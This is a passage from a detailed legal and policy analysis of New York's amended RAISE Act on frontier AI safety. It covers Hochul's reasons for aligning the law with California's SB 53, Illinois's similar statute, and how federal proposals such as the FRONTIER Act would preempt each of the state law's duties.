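But the argument is weak in court. *Ross* rejected an almost automatic rule against state laws that influence business elsewhere, and the justices did not limit that holding to laws unique to one state. Massachusetts had already adopted a pork law like California's, and the farm groups still lost. A judge willing to weigh burdens might add up the costs of several states' laws, but if the laws are nearly identical, each one adds little to the total.

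A challenger could instead invoke the Constitution's Compact Clause, which forbids states to make agreements with each other without Congress's consent. The Supreme Court considered matching state laws in *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), after Massachusetts and Connecticut both opened their banking markets to other New England states. The Court doubted that the laws formed a compact, because the states had created no joint body, neither law depended on the other, and each state could repeal its own law at any time. The same is true of the New York and California AI laws.

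The complaint is more useful in politics, since Congress can override state rules simply because it prefers a national decision, without proving that the states violated the Constitution.

### Why Hochul asked for California's text

There are four main explanations for the rewrite, and more than one may be true. Hochul may have wanted to shield the law from a federal challenge, answer the industry's complaint about differing state rules, or keep AI companies in New York. Or she may just have been doing routine bargaining with the sponsors.

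#### The federal threat

Hochul sent her rewrite to the legislature on Tuesday 9 December 2025, according to a source quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), which credits Lapowsky's article with breaking the news. Trump signed his order two days later. The rewrite could still have been a response to the draft order that leaked in November, or to Trump's announcement earlier that week that he would sign an order creating "One Rulebook".

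But if Hochul was trying to avoid a federal attack, SB 53 was an odd law to copy, since the leaked draft had criticised it by name. A more plausible version of the theory is that she expected SB 53 to become the national standard, as Lapowsky says some people had suggested. A New York law that already matched the federal standard would have been at less risk from Congress. No public statement by Hochul supports either version.

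The negotiations after 11 December are stronger evidence against the theory. Hochul's proposal gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened. According to City & State, the final deal she accepted set a 72-hour deadline and required a report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. She also accepted a new oversight office with broader authority than California has.

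Bores said these talks succeeded in the week of the signing, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). So Hochul agreed to tougher reporting rules just after Trump told two agencies to look into that kind of rule. If legal safety had been her priority, she would have had the most reason to refuse these concessions.

#### What the negotiators said

Hochul gave two reasons for the changes when she signed the bill. In her approval message, she objected that the June text was too vague and welcomed "standardized criteria" for safety frameworks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the amendments met that objection by aligning the bill with California's law. In her press release, Hochul said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind.

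Hochul gave a public explanation for the shift in both her message and her press release, so Phillips-Robins and Singer overstated their point when they wrote that she gave none. But in neither document did she explain why she wanted to replace the whole bill instead of tightening its definitions, or mention a risk of losing in court.

The sponsors described the deal as a victory over both Trump and the industry. Bores said they had defeated Trump's "attempt to stop RAISE through executive action" and proved that SB 53 was not the ceiling on AI safety. Gounardes told City & State that the law was "the strongest law in the country". Their joint announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists the ways the law goes beyond California's. This suggests that the sponsors saw differences from SB 53 as achievements rather than legal risks. They also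 had political reasons to present a compromise as a win, particularly Bores, who was running for Congress.

The bill documents don't support the shielding theory either. In his memo introducing the bill, Bores asked for a safety plan, an outside review of it, protection for whistleblowers and disclosure of major incidents. He described these as what AI companies need to do with a promising and dangerous technology, MultiState reports. The findings in S. 8828 discuss transparency, public trust and prompt reporting, but do not mention lawsuits, federal policy or California.

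#### The industry's objections

The evidence for industry influence is better, though it shows what companies asked for more clearly than why Hochul agreed. Axios reported that technology lobbyists had argued for uniform state laws so that companies knew what to expect. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the rewrite would also have removed provisions the industry opposed. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy", almost the same point Hochul made with her phrase about a unified benchmark.

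Her proposal did not follow all of the lobby's requests. Tech:NYC had preferred some of the June text's wording to California's, but Hochul's rewrite ignored those preferences, according to Lapowsky's unnamed sources. This is consistent with Hochul wanting to match California's law rather than negotiate each clause.

Some accounts suggest that money influenced the rewrite. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started running advertisements against Bores that same week. Route Fifty reported that the fund had pledged $100 million against candidates who favoured regulation, and noted that Hochul faced re-election in 2026. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one source told Lapowsky. The American Prospect quoted sources who suggested that Hochul had held the bill for months to extract as much as possible from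 both sides.

These are guesses by people who disliked the rewrite, and none claimed to have heard it from Hochul. Her campaign also received money from the other side, as Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for it. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

Phillips-Robins and Singer draw the milder inference that Hochul probably chose SB 53 because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* similarly attributes the final text to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Both explanations fit the sequence of events without requiring a secret deal.

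#### Keeping AI companies in New York

Devoe also said that Hochul had "been at the forefront of the innovation economy", and Tech:NYC thanked her for supporting the state's AI industry. That year, New York had put $90 million into Empire AI, its public research computing project. So Hochul clearly cared about attracting AI businesses.

It is less clear how copying SB 53 would help her do that. Moving from Manhattan to New Jersey would not free a company from the law if it still served New Yorkers. A lighter law might still have made New York look friendly to the industry, though the registration fee suggests otherwise. Nobody involved appears to have said that she chose California's text to create that impression.

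#### Ordinary bargaining

Hochul's methods were normal for New York. Besides using chapter amendments, a governor can leave a controversial bill until the end of the year, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explained in June 2025, months before the federal order. For example, lawmakers passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, but Hochul did not request the bill until 22 December, and she vetoed it.

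The sponsors had also made concessions before she became involved. Earlier amendments had removed outside audits and whistleblower protections, two of the four requirements in Bores's original memo.

Proposing to replace the entire bill was still an aggressive way to open negotiations. Route Fifty reported that legislators saw it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and that sources thought a veto was likely if the governor would not compromise. Both sides eventually did compromise.

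| What the legislators gave up | What they kept or won back |
|---|---|
| The ban on releasing dangerous models | The 72-hour deadline |
| The threshold based on computing costs | Reports based on reasonable belief |
| Coverage of distilled models | A dedicated office that can write rules |
| Fines of $10 million and $30 million | A $3 million maximum for repeat violations |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul had wanted a flat maximum penalty of $1 million. Legislators also won small wording changes. A framework must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each risk, while her proposal would have required only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

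Bargaining explains the final text well, but not why Hochul started from California's law. The industry's argument for uniform rules explains that best and is also closest to her own words. Fear of a federal lawsuit may have played a part in private, but there is little public evidence for it beyond the signing of the federal order and the RAISE Act eight days apart.

Aligning New York's law with California's could bring some of the same benefits even if the motives differed. The first complaint in Trump's order is about a patchwork of state rules, so a governor who aligned the two laws to please the industry also gave New York an answer to that complaint.

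### Illinois and the idea of a shared state standard

Early commentary on the alignment was mostly favourable. Phillips-Robins and Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in February 2026, argued that the worst fears of people who wanted federal preemption had not come true for frontier AI, since two states had passed laws and developers did not yet face a large additional burden. They thought the next question was whether other states would join.

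Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It uses the same scope, definitions and core duties as the California and New York laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. It also requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, which no other American state does.

All three states also let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). That makes it harder to portray the states as trying to shut out the federal government. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered similar bills, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats as signs of an emerging consensus.

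*Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), John Bailey's report for AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, grouped the three laws together and called mandated transparency "the right starting point". Bailey argued that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. His support will not influence a judge much, but it suggests that the approach California and New York share can appeal to people who are wary of regulation. The June text, which banned the release of dangerous models, would have been less likely to win that support.

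The GW center goes further and calls the three laws "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". The resemblance does not prove coordination. Legislators often copy bills from other states, and the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says only that SB 53 inspired the other two. Even if a challenger found evidence of a plan, the states could still rely on *Northeast Bancorp*, since each can change its law without asking the others.

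Illinois's law is therefore evidence that states now share a basic standard, but not that they have settled on a single set of rules. Some in the industry had hoped that two matching laws would make stronger ones harder to pass, but Illinois passed a stronger one less than seven months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Bores had argued that California's law should be a floor, and so far it appears to be one.

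The Illinois law probably reduces New York's legal risk a little. A developer that objects to state regulation of frontier AI would now have more reason to challenge Illinois's audit requirements than New York's disclosure requirements.

California may soon end the alignment. On 18 November 2026, Newsom proposed mandatory outside oversight, minimum safety standards and a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). He also wants to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

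If California's legislature agrees, California will have gone further than the law New York copied. Companies would then have a stronger reason to sue California first. But New York could no longer argue in court that the two states require nearly the same thing, unless it passed matching rules. The proposed successor to the RAISE Act would introduce audits by state-licensed auditors. If California chose different auditors or set different standards for them, developers would face a real patchwork.

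## How Congress could displace the New York law

Congress could end most of the amended law's duties with one sentence in a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, contains a sentence written for that purpose, but neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill as of early December 2026.

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI and replaced their laws with almost nothing. The main proposals of 2026 would preempt state laws and impose federal duties on developers, many of them taken from those same laws.

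### Why a statute is the strongest route

If Congress enacted an express preemption clause, a developer could challenge the New York law by showing that it falls within the clause's wording, without having to prove that it burdens interstate commerce or compels speech. Courts would not start with a presumption in the state's favor, because the Supreme Court said in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that it does not presume against preemption when a statute has an express clause.

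The Constitution limits how Congress can displace state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to act or refrain from acting. The Court distinguished the airline deregulation law, which forbids states to regulate fares and routes, because its effect is to give airlines a right to operate free of such rules. A clause that freed AI developers from state disclosure rules should pass the same test.

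That leaves the question of which state laws a clause covers, and the 2026 proposals answer it differently.

### The proposals since the December order

#### The White House framework

In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. It also said states should not regulate AI development at all, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

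States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and would still control zoning for AI infrastructure and their own use of AI. The December order has similar exceptions for child safety, data centres and state procurement. Neither document makes an exception for laws on catastrophic risk, such as New York's.

#### The June draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, quotes the draft's definition of development, which covers what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it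 meets the safety thresholds for release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents to a Commerce Department centre and hire licensed outside assessors. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as "federalizing" the RAISE Act and its counterparts in California and Illinois. It lists other laws, such as California's training-data law, as the ones the draft would preempt. Whether its law was called federalized or preempted, New York would have enforced a federal standard instead of its own.

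#### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the provisions on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Under section 9 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state could adopt or enforce a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

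- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk;
- outside auditing and verification;
- incident reporting.

The ban has no expiry date. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the RAISE Act as one of three state laws the clause is aimed at.

#### The Senate talks and child safety

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating their own bill. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report, the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September and do not appear to have done so since.

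Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety legislation. Child safety was also an issue for the June draft in the House, whose opponents included child-safety advocates. Bullock warned that the draft might block state laws on children's use of chatbots if companies could comply with those laws only by changing how they trained their models.

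The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves state laws that protect minors. This exception does not protect the RAISE Act, and it could make the bill more likely to pass by removing a reason to oppose it.

#### The Anthropic bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", so it is too early to say how much of the New York law the bill would displace.

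### What the House clauses would do to each New York duty

The table gives estimates because no court has interpreted either clause. The estimates in the FRONTIER Act column also depend on the clause applying to existing state laws, which is open to dispute.

| New York duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Probably displaced | Displaced |
| Follow that framework | Probably displaced | Unclear |
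| Publish risk assessments | Probably displaced | Displaced |
| Publish basic facts about a model | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Report incidents | Partly displaced | Displaced |
| Send the state summaries of internal risk | Unclear | Displaced |
| Make no false statements about risk | Probably survives | Probably displaced |
| Register and share the office's costs | Partly displaced | Unclear |

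#### Development or deployment

The June draft's definition of development included decisions about which tests to run and which thresholds to apply before releasing a model. New York would have argued that its framework requirement regulates publishing rather than development, but large developers must also follow their frameworks, which cover those decisions.

Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does rather than how it is labeled. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned a California ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk. The Supreme Court treated the ban as a rule about running slaughterhouses, a subject that federal law barred states from regulating. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also expected the June clause to affect laws like the RAISE Act most.

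Incidents can happen before or after deployment. The theft of an unreleased model's weights would occur during development, but if a released model carried out a cyberattack, New York could call the report a post-deployment matter. The state might therefore have kept only part of its incident reporting, and developers would have had to work out which reports were still required.

#### Disclosure and false statements

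The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this difficulty because it lists subjects instead of relying on the line between development and deployment. One clause covers disclosures to "any State, member of the public, or other person" about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and about the results of its tests. New York's frameworks, published assessments and confidential summaries all fit that description. A separate paragraph of the bill covers incident reports. The clause probably doesn't cover a list of the languages a model supports, but the power to require one would be of little use to New York.

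The ban on false statements is harder to classify. New York could argue that forbidding a company to lie is different from requiring it to disclose information. In *Altria v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court let smokers sue over allegedly deceptive cigarette advertising because their claims relied on a general duty not to deceive, which the federal labelling law did not displace. The RAISE Act's ban applies only to AI developers and only to catastrophic risk, so it looks much more like the rules the FRONTIER Act forbids.

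New York's general law against deceptive business practices would remain in force, because the bill preserves laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". Attorney General Letitia James could still use it against a company that misled customers about safety. It would be less useful against false statements made to a regulator or in a political debate.

#### Duties the clause may miss

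The bill's first subject area is the *disclosure* of safety practices. New York also requires large developers to follow the practices they describe, and none of the three areas clearly covers that duty. The state could argue that it may still require a company to write a safety plan and follow it, as long as the company doesn't have to publish it. A developer would answer that this would undermine the federal scheme. The gap is odd in a clause aimed at the RAISE Act, and Congress could close it by adding a few words.

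It is also unclear whether the bill would block state registration requirements. The bill mentions registration in its paragraph on outside audits, which covers assessments of whether a developer complies with certain requirements, "including" any requirement to obtain registration. Read literally, this stops a state from ordering an outside check on registration but not from requiring registration. The sponsors probably meant to stop both. New York would also argue that its disclosure statement concerns who owns a company and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

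The clause may also leave room for stricter state laws. A state might be able to ban the release of dangerous models, a measure New York gave up in its negotiations with Hochul, because such a ban is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report. A developer could reasonably argue that the ban conflicts with section 8, which lets the Commerce Secretary suspend dangerous models, but that section expressly bars only other *federal* officials from doing so. The bill would, however, clearly block the audits in New York's proposed successor law.

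#### What counts as a "new" obligation

The RAISE Act could survive in full, depending on what "new" means. If it means obligations that states create after Congress acts, New York's existing duties would survive. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, New York could enforce duties that match federal law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court similarly read a ban on additional state rules for medical devices as permitting lawsuits over duties identical to federal ones.

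The sponsors evidently intended neither result, since their summary names the RAISE Act as a target. But judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a summary from one member's office. The word "enforce" supports the sponsors' reading, because states normally enforce laws that already exist. Still, a bill meant to displace three particular laws could name them or drop the word "new".

### What would replace the New York duties

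Bullock reports that parts of the June draft follow California's SB 53 almost word for word. The July bill is closer than the June draft to New York's version.

| | Amended New York law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Covers a model deceiving its developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration with ownership details | Yes | No | Yes |
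| Outside audits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine for the main duties | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act resembles New York's law even in small details. Both require privately held developers to name anyone who owns at least 5 per cent, and publicly traded ones to name anyone who owns at least 50 per cent. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline and a disclosure programme, so the sponsors may have copied either state, but New York adopted these terms first. The Act fits well with CSIS's earlier suggestion that modest state laws could provide a blueprint for a federal framework that preempts them.

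New York would keep some power to enforce the copied duties but could no longer change the rules. A state attorney general who opted in could receive the confidential federal reports and sue developers under the federal law. If a large developer went 30 days without publishing a framework, New York's attorney general could seek up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, New York's case would have to wait.

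#### Companies that neither law would reach

The federal framework requirement would not cover every company that New York's does. Suppose a frontier developer had $600 million in revenue last year and has spent $400 million on AI development over the past three years. New York treats it as a large developer, so it must publish and follow a framework. The FRONTIER Act would count a developer as large only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. This company would still owe the federal government transparency and incident reports, but no government could require it to publish a framework.

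The preemption clause also covers more developers than the bill's duties do. The duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, while the clause protects developers of any AI model. If a future model became dangerous with less computation, federal law would not require its developer to disclose the risks, and states could not require it either. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

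State requirements could also end before the federal ones begin. The bill gives no separate starting date for its preemption clause, which would normally take effect when the bill became law. If that happened on 1 March 2027, New York would lose its framework requirement at once, but existing large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish federal frameworks. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August 2027 to set up a system for incident reports. Companies might well leave their existing frameworks online, though no law in New York, California or Illinois could require them to. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

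### The case for one national standard

Congressman Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. For frontier safety, that argument is mostly about future state laws, since the three existing ones are so similar.

Bullock, who works on AI safety law, makes a stronger argument about competence. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. New York's oversight office can write rules, but he doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal government could. He also argues that the federal government will eventually have to handle the national-security risks of AI and should start building the expertise now.

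Much then depends on the Commerce Department, which would run the federal system and is already months late with its list of state laws. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. He thinks a federal statute would be useful even if officials enforced it poorly at first, because further evidence of the risks could make the Trump administration more willing to use it. That argument is weaker if the states have lost their own laws in the meantime.

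### The case for keeping state laws for now

In an earlier essay, *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) compares AI with electricity. Cities regulated electric power first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress gave a federal agency control of wholesale sales between states in 1935. Nobody could have worked out that division of authority five or ten years after the technology appeared. If Congress had excluded the states at the start, he argues, federal officials would have had to license electricians.

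He therefore recommends that Congress preempt narrow categories of state law, and only where it has decided on a federal policy. For example, a federal transparency law could replace state transparency laws but should not also block state rules on self-driving cars. Congress has sometimes preempted state rules to deregulate, as it did with air fares in 1978. But it knew the airline industry well by then, and it left most state aviation laws alone.

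Bullock concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good, even though he considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed. His main concern was losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more capable. Congress has found it much harder than states have to pass AI laws, so an inadequate federal standard could last for years. But he called replacing state rules on transparency, auditing and incidents with federal rules on the same subjects "a very reasonable compromise".

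The FRONTIER Act comes close to that exchange. It covers a narrower range of subjects than the June draft, but it protects developers who have no matching federal duties. It also lacks the three-year limit that would have forced Congress to reconsider. Bullock's worry about locking in the rules of 2026 therefore still applies, although the Commerce Department would have to review its requirements for frameworks every year.

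Most other reactions to the June draft were hostile. Industry, civil-society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Safety advocates responded more favorably to the July bill. Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now called it "the strongest federal frontier bill to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was more reserved in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

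Congress could also create federal duties without preempting the state ones. New York's oversight office can already accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, and it could easily accept the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. A developer could publish one framework that satisfied both governments. Keeping both sets of duties would leave some duplication, including two registrations and two sets of fees, but avoid a period with no enforceable rules. The case for federal regulation is strong, and it does not depend on cancelling the state laws before the federal system works.

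### After the November elections

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says the elections could bring a federal standard but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

The result makes a bare moratorium much less likely. Republicans attached the 2025 version to a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority, and they will no longer have that majority. Ordinary bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support, as well as Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Republicans can therefore still demand preemption in exchange for a federal safety law, and Trahan's sponsorship shows that at least some Democrats would accept that trade.

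The current bills have little time left. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Supporters could still try to attach a preemption clause to a bill that Congress has to pass, as Republicans tried with the defence bill in late 2025. Unless it passes first, the FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York law takes effect, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
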